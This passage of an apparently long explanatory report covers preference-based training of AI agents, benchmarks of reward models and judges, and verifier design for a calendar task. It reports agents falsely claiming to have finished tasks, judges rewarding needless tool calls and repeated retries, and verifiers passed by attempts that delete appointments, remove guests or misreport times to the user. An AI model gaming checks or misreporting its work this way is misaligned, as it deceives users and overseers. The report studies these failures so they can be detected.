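| Gemma 2, 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking added between 1.1 and 2.5 points in every case. For the first Gemma model, the choice of which model to use in the log ratio mattered even more. The main runs replaced the starting model with the latest policy after each iteration. With the starting model kept throughout, accuracy reached only 79.9 and 48.0, so the penalty for drifting from that model was holding back useful learning.

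### Long and short attempts

Shi and colleagues' method, DMPO, replaces the many different Zs with a single Z for all steps. It does this by penalising the policy for changing how often it visits each combination of state and action, instead of for changing its choice in each state. Each trajectory's summed reward then contains one β log Z per step, so these terms cancel only if both trajectories have the same length. If β log Z is 0.1, a 5-step winner and a 15-step loser leave a difference of one point that is unrelated to how good either was. DMPO removes this difference by dividing each trajectory's summed reward by a factor that depends on its length.

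The sum in Xiong and colleagues' derivation has no such leftover, because only the starting value remains. But length can still cause problems. If a losing agent repeats a useless action 50 times, the loss includes 50 log ratios for that action. Training can then fit the label by making the repetition less likely, while barely changing the probability of the early mistake that led to it.

DMPO's final loss gives each action a weight:

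weight of step t = γ^t × (1 − γ^(T − t)) / (1 − γ^T)

Here T is the number of steps, t starts at 0, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. With γ at 0.5, the weights in a three-step trajectory are 1, 0.43 and 0.14, and even a very long trajectory has a total weight below 2. These weights suit a task where choosing the wrong event at the start makes the whole task fail, but they are less suitable if the agent's worst mistake is to email the wrong person at the end.

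Shi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on pairs of expert and model trajectories. When many of the losing trajectories were full of repeated or meaningless actions, a Llama 2 model's average reward on a simulated shopping site was 66.6 with DMPO and 64.1 with plain DPO. DMPO also scored higher on unfamiliar science experiments (58.4 against 57.6) but lower on familiar household tasks (43.3 against 47.4). In a separate test with a Mistral model, DPO's results fell quickly as the losing trajectories got longer, while DMPO's fell much less.

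Cleaner pairs improved scores more than the new loss did. After Shi and colleagues removed the low-quality losing trajectories, DMPO scored 70.1 on the shopping site and 61.7 on the unfamiliar science experiments, compared with 69.8 and 61.1 for ETO. Song and colleagues had reported 65.0 for ETO on those experiments, so differences between runs of the same method can exceed DMPO's advantage. Shi and colleagues also describe their loss as an approximation, since there may be no policy that visits states in exactly the proportions the theory requires.

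### Preferences over whole conversations

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that every trajectory has a score, but some preferences can't be expressed as scores. If labellers choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, no scores reproduce these rates, and the best fit gives all three the same score.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. When two competitors both use such a policy, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In the paper's method, MTPO, a policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which finished conversation is better. Training shifts the policy towards replies that lead to wins against its own current behaviour and penalises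 it for moving away from the starting model.

Comparing finished conversations also avoids having to judge a reply before its effects are known. A car dealer's high opening price may put the customer off, or it may lead to a successful negotiation. Likewise, a clarifying question looks worse than a direct answer until the user replies to it.

The main experiment trained small T5 models to play a teacher whose student prefers a particular way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, wrote the example conversations and supplied the preferences, so the experiment used no human judgements. With 3-billion-parameter models, RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single replies in 82% of comparisons, and a variant of MTPO beat whole-conversation RLHF in 86%. With 770-million-parameter models, the figures were 55% and 71%.

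For one of the single-reply baselines, Shani and colleagues accounted for later effects by continuing the conversation from each reply to the end before labelling the pair. Whole-conversation RLHF still won 59% of comparisons against this baseline, according to a smaller judge model. They suggest that such labels become wrong as training changes how the policy continues a conversation.

A second experiment directly compared preferences with rewards. A model acting as a car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, which another model extracted from the conversation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price scored 58.4. MTPO scored 57.1 when it received only preferences computed from prices, and 58.6 with a preference model trained on such comparisons in advance. The Bradley-Terry version of the last set-up scored 53.2. MTPO therefore scored about as well with preferences as ordinary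 reinforcement learning did with prices, but a formula generated the preferences from the true prices, and real labellers are unlikely to be so consistent.

### Two futures from one turn

A common shortcut for long conversations is to take the history from a dataset and train only the last reply. The policy then learns to continue conversations that some other model conducted, and may do badly when it has to deal with the results of its own earlier replies. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address this with a method called REFUEL:

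1. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies at that turn and continues both conversations to the end.
3. A reward model scores each finished conversation.
4. The policy trains to make its preference between the two replies match the difference in the final scores.

In the last step, training reduces the squared error in

(1/η) × (log ratio of reply 1 − log ratio of reply 2) ≈ score 1 − score 2

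The log ratios compare the new policy with the current one, and η sets the size of the update. If η is 1 and the two replies score 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's should become about 1.5 times what it was.

The two conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, so the difference in their scores equals, on average, the difference in value between the two replies. A single pair may reflect a lucky response from the user, but minimizing squared error fits the average difference, so luck tends to cancel over many pairs, unlike in multi-step DPO.

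Gao and colleagues used REFUEL to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model playing the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's. REFUEL won 56.6% of these comparisons on average, and the best other training method won 54.2%. The 70-billion-parameter model won 61.2%, but REFUEL won more often than it did in the fourth and fifth turns. Each turn's figure comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about two points, so REFUEL's lead over the other training methods is uncertain. Its lead was clearer in a test with prepared user questions from the same dataset, at 79.6% against 73.4%.

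To apply REFUEL to an agent, a developer must be able to restart an attempt from the middle. For a conversation, this only requires feeding the transcript up to that point back into the model. If the agent has changed a calendar or code repository, the developer must also restore it to its earlier state. This is possible in a sandbox that can save snapshots, but not after the agent has sent a real email.

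Several later methods compare something smaller than a whole trajectory. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists SDPO, a DPO variant for social agents that works on dialogue segments. The 2026 successors to ETO described earlier compare branches or single actions from a shared state, so luck and differences in length can build up over less of the trajectory.

### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

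A preference between two trajectories contains less information than their two rewards. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that, under certain conditions, learning from preferences is still not much harder than learning from rewards.

The proof places an interface between the labellers and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of all reward functions consistent with the labellers' answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the remaining functions give it roughly the same value. If they do, the interface returns that value without consulting the labellers. Otherwise, labellers compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times. The interface estimates the difference in reward from the share of wins and discards the functions that don't fit.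 The algorithm needs no more attempts in the environment than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the possible reward functions are, not on how long the algorithm trains.

For this to work, the true reward must be in the set from the beginning. Labellers must also choose according to a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, and their choices must contain some randomness. Without randomness, comparisons show which result is better but not by how much. Suppose a meeting can go well, acceptably or badly, and labellers always prefer the better result. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit their choices perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5, however many results they compare. Now suppose the agent must choose between a safe slot that is certain to be acceptable and a risky one with equal chances of going well or badly. The safe slot is worth 0 under both sets of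 rewards, but the risky slot is worth −0.25 on average under the first and +0.25 under the second.

The exact formula matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, labellers prefer the best result to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. Both Bradley-Terry and a different curve fit these numbers. A gamble between the best and worst results beats the middle one if the chance of the best is above 62% under Bradley-Terry, or above 60% under the other curve. More data won't remove this small difference.

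For agent tasks, the hardest requirement to meet is repeated comparison of the same pair. To estimate a 70% preference with a standard error of five percentage points, a developer needs 84 independent answers about one pair, which would take 132 hours at the 94 minutes per pair estimated earlier for careful reading. A single labeller would probably give the same answer each time, so the developer would need many labellers who share the same underlying reward.

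Longer tasks can make this far worse. If every step can earn up to one point, a 10-step trajectory may be 10 points better than the reference. Labellers would then choose it 99.995% of the time, and telling a lead of 10 points from one of 9 would take a very large number of answers. The number of comparisons in the theorem grows with the inverse square of the formula's slope, so raising the largest possible difference from 3 points to 10 multiplies that number by about a million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and conjecture that a better analysis could reduce it. The problem doesn't arise when the total stays between 0 and 1 regardless of length, as in a task that the agent either completes or fails.

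### When are totals enough?

A related problem is whether a developer who knows only each trajectory's total reward loses much compared with one who knows the reward of every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the loss can be modest. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the known totals as closely as possible, then hands them to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most proportional to

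H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions / δ) / number of trajectories)

H is the number of steps, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and C measures how well the data cover what the policy does. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. This is a large increase, but the growth isn't exponential in the number of steps.

The result guarantees accurate averages for whole policies, but the individual step rewards can still be wrong. It is therefore consistent with the ambiguity between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2).

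The result then depends on C. Each combination of state and action has a ratio, which is the probability that the policy reaches it divided by the probability that the data-collecting policy did. C is the largest of these ratios. For example, a new policy might choose a certain action 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, where the data-collecting policy chose it 50% of the time. If the next state doesn't depend on earlier choices, the ratio for that action is 1.8 at every step, but the ratio for the whole sequence is 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Earlier analyses used the ratio for whole sequences, so the theorem can improve on them exponentially. Jia and colleagues extend it to preferences between trajectories and to DPO.

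For language-model agents, however, most of the improvement can disappear. Gao, Xiong, Shi and their colleagues all define the state as the full transcript so far. The last state and action therefore make up the entire trajectory, so C is also 127,000 in the example. A developer could define the state more narrowly, as the current contents of the calendar database, so that many trajectories pass through the same states. But this fits the theory only if the agent's choices depend on nothing else, which isn't true of an agent that remembers what a colleague told it three steps ago.

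The theorem also assumes that the data contain the true totals. If an attempt removed two busy guests but still passed a weak check, it would count as a success, and the fit would have to assign some of the reward for that success to the attempt's actions.

Jia and colleagues prove that when a developer can also restart attempts from intermediate states, it is safe to use an action's *advantage* as the step reward. The advantage is how much the action changes the expected result under some fixed policy. Rewarding the expected result itself can lead to a worse policy. For example, if an agent with an 80% chance of success checks the same calendar again, it would earn another 0.8 for an action that achieved nothing and has an advantage of zero.

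## How accurately do reward models and judges score agent trajectories?

Every training method described so far needs a way to decide which trajectories are better. People read too slowly to do this throughout training, so developers often use a reward model or a judge instead. Researchers measure the accuracy of these models by collecting trajectories, establishing the correct verdict for each, and counting how often the model's verdict matches. Accuracy ranges from no better than chance to about 90%, partly because some test sets are much harder than others.

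### Choosing the better of two trajectories

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 trajectory pairs from agents that use software tools. In 484 pairs, the agent has to plan a complex task. Another 361 test how it recovers from errors, 275 involve requests that no available tool can help with, and 51 involve requests it should refuse.

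Several models attempted each task many times, and these natural attempts make up 70% of the trajectories. The rest were deliberately damaged. Fixed rules produced 8%, for example by dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call. For the other 22%, a language model took a high-scoring trajectory and made a small change to the agent's text, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged. For instance, the edited agent might recommend a meeting time that fits the user's original request but not the revised one. Good and bad trajectories have nearly the same average length in every group except the refusals, so a judge gains little by favoring longer answers.

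Model judges also supplied the labels. Three judge scores on a five-point scale determined each trajectory's quality, a further review dealt with large disagreements, and a final check compared the two trajectories directly. Two people then independently compared 291 of the pairs, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. People can evidently make these comparisons consistently, but the kappa doesn't measure whether they agreed with the models' labels, so mistakes the models share may remain in the benchmark.

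Six of the 21 evaluators tested were scalar reward models, which score each trajectory separately, as in the Bradley-Terry set-up. The others compared both trajectories and chose one. They were given each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second position. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of five evaluators got right. Guessing would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Refusals |
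|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (judge) | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 |
| Inf-ORM, 70B (scalar reward model) | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 (judge) | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar reward model) | 66.5 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 8B (judge) | 50.7 | 36.2 | 51.6 | 49.5 |

Qwen-Plus had the best average. GPT-5 was far better on refusals but did worse than guessing on the hardest planning tasks. All six scalar reward models scored between 49% and 59% on refusals. With only 51 pairs, random guessing would score 50% with a standard error of seven points, so these scores are no good evidence that the models can tell a proper refusal from unsafe help. The scalar models did much better on error recovery, where an error message in the log gives them an explicit cue.

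An evaluator with 70% accuracy can still be useful. In a separate test, an agent made four attempts at each task in BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, and an evaluator picked one. Random picks scored 49.3, and always picking the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus's picks scored 55.1, achieving almost half of the possible gain. The 8B Skywork model achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain, although it scored only 3.5 points below Qwen-Plus on Plan-RewardBench.

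### Rewarding effort

Some of the judges' errors follow a pattern that an agent could learn to exploit. Judges often preferred an agent that called a tool when none was needed, so an agent that searches the calendar before explaining what "EOD" means might beat one that simply answers. They also tended to reward any retry after a tool error, even when the agent repeated exactly the same failed call. In both cases, they seem to have treated activity as a sign of progress.

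Other errors come from losing track of the conversation. If a user moves a request from Friday to Monday halfway through, weak judges may favour the agent that completes the Friday version because its tool calls all succeeded. On unsafe requests, judges often overlooked a violation at the end of a long, otherwise helpful conversation. They also preferred agents that claimed to lack the right tools over agents that refused on principle, although an agent that refuses only for lack of tools stops refusing once it has them.

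Evaluators' accuracy held fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several did worse than guessing. Judges that compared two trajectories declined most steeply, probably because they had to read both at once. The sharp drop is probably based on few examples, since even in the hardest planning group a pair averages about 13,000 tokens. When length is measured in turns instead, judges still chose correctly 66% of the time beyond 30 turns, while scalar reward models did so only 52% of the time.

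### Pass or fail

Comparing two trajectories shows which is better, but both may have failed, so many developers ask a judge whether a single trajectory succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 web-agent trajectories that six experts had labelled for success, side effects and pointless repetition. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, had a *precision* of 69.8%, meaning that about three in ten of the trajectories it accepted as successful had actually failed.

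*CUARewardBench* (Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) reports somewhat better results on desktop software, where it compared judges with human labels for 272 trajectories and 346 single steps. The best single judge, GLM-4.5V, had a precision of 82.9% and an accuracy of 80.1%. A more relaxed prompt raised its accuracy to 82.0% but lowered its precision to 76.8%. No model judged more than 68% of the single steps correctly.

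The team also examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes. In 19, the judge interpreted the evidence correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In 16, it misread the screen, for example by missing that an agent had left the last few characters of a line without strikethrough. Another eight came from gaps in its knowledge of the software. In one of these, an agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text, and the judge failed to distinguish between the two, which are separate settings in Ubuntu.

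OSReward, the 2026 benchmark whose labelling took about 800 hours, is broader and includes much newer judges. Sun and colleagues had agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families carry out tasks of up to 100 steps on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. The three annotators all agreed on 75% of the trajectories, and two senior reviewers examined each of the others. After the reviewers discarded flawed recordings, 1,019 trajectories remained, with 440 successes and 579 failures. The annotators counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent guessed or remembered it instead of finding it in the environment.

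Each of the 27 judges read the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions, along with the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both at 89.5%. Qwen3-VL-30B was the least accurate at 69.4%. The two leading judges came out in April and May 2026 and are no longer the newest models, so the best accuracy available now is probably higher.

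Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better models. GPT-4o, the most precise judge in *AgentRewardBench*, has a precision of about 70% on OSReward too, calculated from its error rates, while Claude Opus 4.8 has a precision of about 86%. But precision also depends on how often agents succeed. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates would have a precision of 48%, because there would be many more failures it could wrongly accept. So even if a judge looks reliable on a balanced benchmark, most of the attempts it accepts may be failures when the agent can barely do the task.

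Phone tasks seem easier to judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods on 931 human-labelled trajectories. A simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots from across the attempt matched or beat more elaborate methods, and reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash. The study's annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% in OSReward and 89.3% on the part of *AgentRewardBench* that two people labelled. The best judges therefore match the final labels about as often as one annotator matches another, but the final labels are better than a single annotator's because people discussed the disputed cases.

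Developers sometimes check only the judge they plan to use, as in *ParaAgent* (2026), where the judge supplies part of the training reward. On 100 trajectories, this judge agreed with human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness to the evidence and 81% about usefulness. Because the sample is small, each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points. The trajectories were also "gold" examples, and the flawed attempts that a policy produces in training may be harder to judge.

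### The hard set

OSReward-Hard contains 284 trajectories, mostly ones that the annotators had disagreed about. Sun and colleagues rechecked each one and deliberately made failures about 70% of the set. Many of these failures look like successes on a quick reading.

Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy dropped to 69.7% on this set, and the average across all judges dropped to 52%. A program that always answered "fail" would also score 69.7%, but the best judge is much more useful because it recognises about 70% of the successes and the program recognises none. *Balanced accuracy* accounts for this by averaging the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it catches. Always answering "fail" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

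| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard set | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0 | 57.0 | 86.0 | 44.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 | 53.8 |
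| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 50.2 |
| Always "fail" | 56.8 | 69.7 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |

GPT-5.2 has higher plain accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the hard set, mainly because it rejects more trajectories, both successful and failed. This raises accuracy when most trajectories are failures. On balanced accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 14 points ahead of GPT-5.2 and close to the best judge.

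The hard set measures how judges handle contested cases, so it doesn't give their error rate in ordinary use. Reward hacking can make contested cases more common during training, though.

### Taking the agent's word for it

Most judges are too lenient. Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumber wrongly rejected successes by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. In two thirds of all errors, the agent stopped before finishing and the judge passed the attempt anyway. A few judges, such as GPT-5.2, wrongly reject successes more often than they wrongly accept failures.

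Sun and colleagues looked for the cause of this leniency by varying the judges' input. Changing which screenshots a judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point, and varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 made no consistent difference. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, which would explain why they are lenient.

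The experiment only partly supports this. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its list of actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, which means much of the useful text recorded what the agent did rather than its opinion of how things went. Accuracy did drop, though, so the agent's reasoning helps judges more often than it misleads them.

Judges sometimes credit agents with actions they did not complete. In one *AgentRewardBench* task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. Another agent was told to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the judge described a completed purchase. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second model audited positive scores that looked suspicious and found 143 that the record did not support. Some of the agents had written text that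 resembled a tool call but had never run anything, and others had got stuck in a loop or run out of time.

Screenshots appear to matter more when a judge has less text to rely on. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested a judge for phone tasks that receives the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and increasing the number of screenshots from one to 48 raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. Its screenshots also cover the whole attempt, while those in OSReward come mostly from the end.

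Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how a judge performs when its input contains no evidence of a fault. A program took correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

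When the same model read the full log and was told to check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. Most of the improvement came from access to the log. Given the log but asked only about the reply, the model still flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than fault-free ones. But when told to check the steps, it did not also check the reply, and it missed 82% of the cases in which the agent had promised the customer something it had made up. These runs had only about six steps and one artificial fault each, so a judge is unlikely to do as well on a 100-step desktop task. But the result supports Sun and colleagues' untested suggestion to tell judges explicitly to verify that the agent completed the task.

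### More thinking and more votes

Letting a judge think longer helps weak models more than strong ones. In OSReward, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.4. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting, the best result in the study by a small margin.

When the same judge scored the same trajectories again, with some randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. Its overall accuracy stayed about the same because the changes went in both directions. This noise can be ignored when measuring only an agent's average success rate, but in training each verdict is the reward for one attempt, so a changed verdict changes that attempt's reward.

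A majority vote among the three best judges gained only about one point over the best judge alone, because the three tend to be wrong about the same trajectories. Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases. This figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because a pool with one judge that accepts everything and another that rejects everything would always contain a right answer, and OSReward's pool includes some judges that lean strongly toward accepting and others that lean strongly toward rejecting.

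Repeated evaluation helped more in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared attempts at command-line tasks. An ordinary judge, which gives each attempt a whole-number score, produced a tie in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model assigns a 60% probability to 15 and 40% to 16, the attempt scores 15.4. With 20 possible scores, this method ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 77.5% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the coarsest version. In separate tests, averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%, and combining three grading criteria raised it to 78.3%, from about 76% for the best single criterion.

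These gains are compatible with OSReward's results. Averaging reduces random error, but it does not correct an error that the same closing message causes every time. Comparing two attempts at the same task also reduces the effect of leniency, because a judge that scores both attempts two points too high still ranks them correctly.

Agreement between judges is more useful if the developer can leave some trajectories unscored. *CUARewardBench* tested a rule that gives a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt all agree. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the rule's "fail" verdicts were correct. The reported rates imply that the rule gave a verdict on about 178 of the 272 trajectories (65%) and was right on 92% of those. The undecided trajectories probably include many of the hardest cases, and the paper does not test how leaving them out would affect training.

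### Training a cheaper judge

Sun and colleagues used the same idea to create training data for their reward model, OS-Shepherd. They collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judges on trajectories from many agents and kept only the trajectories with nearly unanimous verdicts. This left about 70,000 trajectories, each with a written explanation from one of the judges. They then trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters, to imitate these explanations and verdicts.

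The trained models still struggled with false successes, so the team collected about 3,100 more examples, mostly false successes that the model got wrong in its default answer but right in some random samples. They trained on these with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the right verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a badly formatted answer. A program assigned these rewards by comparing the reward model's verdict with a label that other models had agreed on.

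On the full set, the 9B model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. On the hard set it rose from 39.4% to 60.2%, but much of that increase came from rejecting more trajectories. The model rejected 57.6% of hard failures, up from 14.1%, but accepted only 66.3% of hard successes, down from 97.7%. Its balanced accuracy therefore rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%, while the 35B model's reached 64.3%.

Broad training data probably helped OS-Shepherd. *CUARewardBench* includes an earlier reward model trained on 860 trajectories, all from Chrome tasks, and it did slightly worse than the general model it started from. OS-Shepherd also improved on its starting models in three existing benchmarks not used in its training. But agreement among judges can't remove the mistakes they all make, so some failed trajectories were probably labeled as successes in the training data.

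The main reason to train such a model is cost. A fairly small training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with the 9B version of OS-Shepherd. Human review would cost about $1.2 million, at 47 minutes per trajectory and $30 an hour.

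The comparison with other cheap judges is closer. At the listed prices, Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $100 for the same run. On the hard set, OS-Shepherd-9B has higher plain accuracy than Gemini 3 Flash (60.2% against 57.0%) but lower balanced accuracy (61.9% against 65.2%). The researchers' description of it as the best judge in its price range therefore holds for plain accuracy but not for balanced accuracy. OS-Shepherd catches more failures and Gemini 3 Flash recognises more successes, so the better choice depends on whether missed failures or missed successes do more harm in training. OS-Shepherd's weights are public, so a laboratory can run it on its own hardware.

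### Grading the successes

In OSReward-Multi, humans also grade the 440 successful trajectories on efficiency and on whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. An agent that moves the wrong meeting and then moves it back would lose marks on both.

Judges were poor at grading efficiency and unrequested actions. GPT-5.5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 68.2% for efficiency and 58.7% for unrequested actions, where giving every trajectory the same grade would score 50%. On unrequested actions, judges gave nearly every trajectory the top grade. *AgentRewardBench* found that GPT-4o mini's warnings about side effects were mostly false alarms, with only about 7% correct. Judges were somewhat better at ranking trajectories by quality than at assigning the right grade, which suggests that they can partly tell better trajectories from worse ones but that their grades are badly calibrated.

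### When a judge and a verifier disagree

Another way to test a judge is to measure how often it agrees with the verifiers that many agent benchmarks include. Sun and colleagues did this on three benchmarks. The best judges' agreement with the verifiers was close to 90% on phone tasks, within about six points of that on web tasks, and roughly 75% on desktop tasks. On the desktop benchmark, OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were attempts that the judge accepted and the verifier rejected. Agreement fell from 76% to 57% on attempts longer than 16 steps.

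Lenient judges could explain this, but so could verifiers that are too strict. OSReward's human labels show that most judges are lenient. *AgentRewardBench* compared both judges and verifiers with expert labels on web tasks, and found that the verifiers recognised only 55.9% of the true successes. In one task, a user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the verifier rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. A judge that accepted the sentence would be counted as wrong in any comparison with that verifier.

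The two kinds of error can distort the same result in opposite directions. The GPT-4o agent's success rate on the WebArena web tasks was 42.3% according to experts, 50.0% according to a GPT-4o judge, and 25.6% according to the verifiers. The verifiers also ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent, the reverse of the experts' ranking.

Settling a disagreement requires examining the attempt itself, and sometimes the record doesn't contain enough information. In one *CUARewardBench* task, an agent compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, as required. The judge couldn't confirm this because none of the screenshots showed the file's size, but a program could have read it from the disk.

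## How are environment rewards built, and how often are they wrong?

A developer building an environment reward has to define in advance what counts as a finished task, precisely enough for a program to check. A person can consider whether an unexpected solution should count, but a verifier applies the same rules to every attempt.

### Four kinds of verifier

For changes to code, the verifier is usually a set of *unit tests*, short programs that call the code and check the result, which the agent doesn't see. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of such tasks, pairs bug reports from open-source Python projects with the fixes the projects adopted. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a program applies the agent's patch, adds the tests that came with the project's own fix, and runs the test files that the fix changed. If they all pass, the patch counts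 as correct, regardless of how it affects behaviour that those files don't cover. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, an agent's patch passed even though it accepts a point with a complex coordinate, which the project's fix rejects with an error.

For tasks that change records, the verifier inspects the database after the agent stops. WorkBench compares the final databases with the intended ones. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's environment for business tasks such as refunds and hotel bookings, uses several smaller checks per task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define its reward as the product of these checks, each of which returns 0 or 1:

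reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

If a customer wants a refund for part of an order, the checks might cover the order's new status, the refund, and whether any unrelated record changed. An agent that refunds the right item but also alters another customer's order gets a reward of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

Some tasks have an answer that a program can look up or calculate. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write puzzle generators with matching verifiers, and 418 passed their quality checks. One puzzle asks for the lowest total along a path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. For a grid with the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, the verifier calculates the answer, 24, and compares it with the model's number. A lucky guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning. Training on these puzzles still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BIG-Bench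 Hard, a set of reasoning problems, from 65.9% to 75.2%. Web agents that look up facts are often graded by the same kind of match, which is why the agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed.

A game's rules define what counts as a win, so there is little room to dispute a reward for winning, but office tasks seldom have such clear rules. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) uses the example of Wordle, which has a tutorial in OpenEnv, an open-source interface between environments and training software. The model has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word, and after each guess it learns which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. It receives a reward of 1 if it finds the word.

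### A verifier for the design review

Here is a small verifier for the calendar task, in simplified Python. It reads the calendar database as the agent left it.

```python
def reward(after):
    review = after.event(REVIEW_ID)
    on_friday = review.start >= FRIDAY_NOON and review.end <= FRIDAY_6PM
    all_free = all(after.no_clash(g, review) for g in review.guests)
    return int(on_friday and all_free)
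```

The event's ID prevents confusion between the two design reviews. But apart from the agent that removes the two busiest guests, several other bad attempts also earn 1:

- The agent deletes a guest's dentist appointment, so the guest is now free.
- It cuts the review from an hour to five minutes to fit a small gap.
- It moves the right review, then moves the other one too.
- It moves the review to 3 p.m. but tells the user 2 p.m.

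A stricter version compares the database before and after the attempt:

```python
def reward(before, after):
    old, new = before.event(REVIEW_ID), after.event(REVIEW_ID)
    on_friday = new.start >= FRIDAY_NOON and new.end <= FRIDAY_6PM
    same_length = new.end - new.start == old.end - old.start
    all_free = all(before.free(g, new.start, new.end) for g in old.guests)
    rest_same = before.without_times(REVIEW_ID) == after.without_times(REVIEW_ID)
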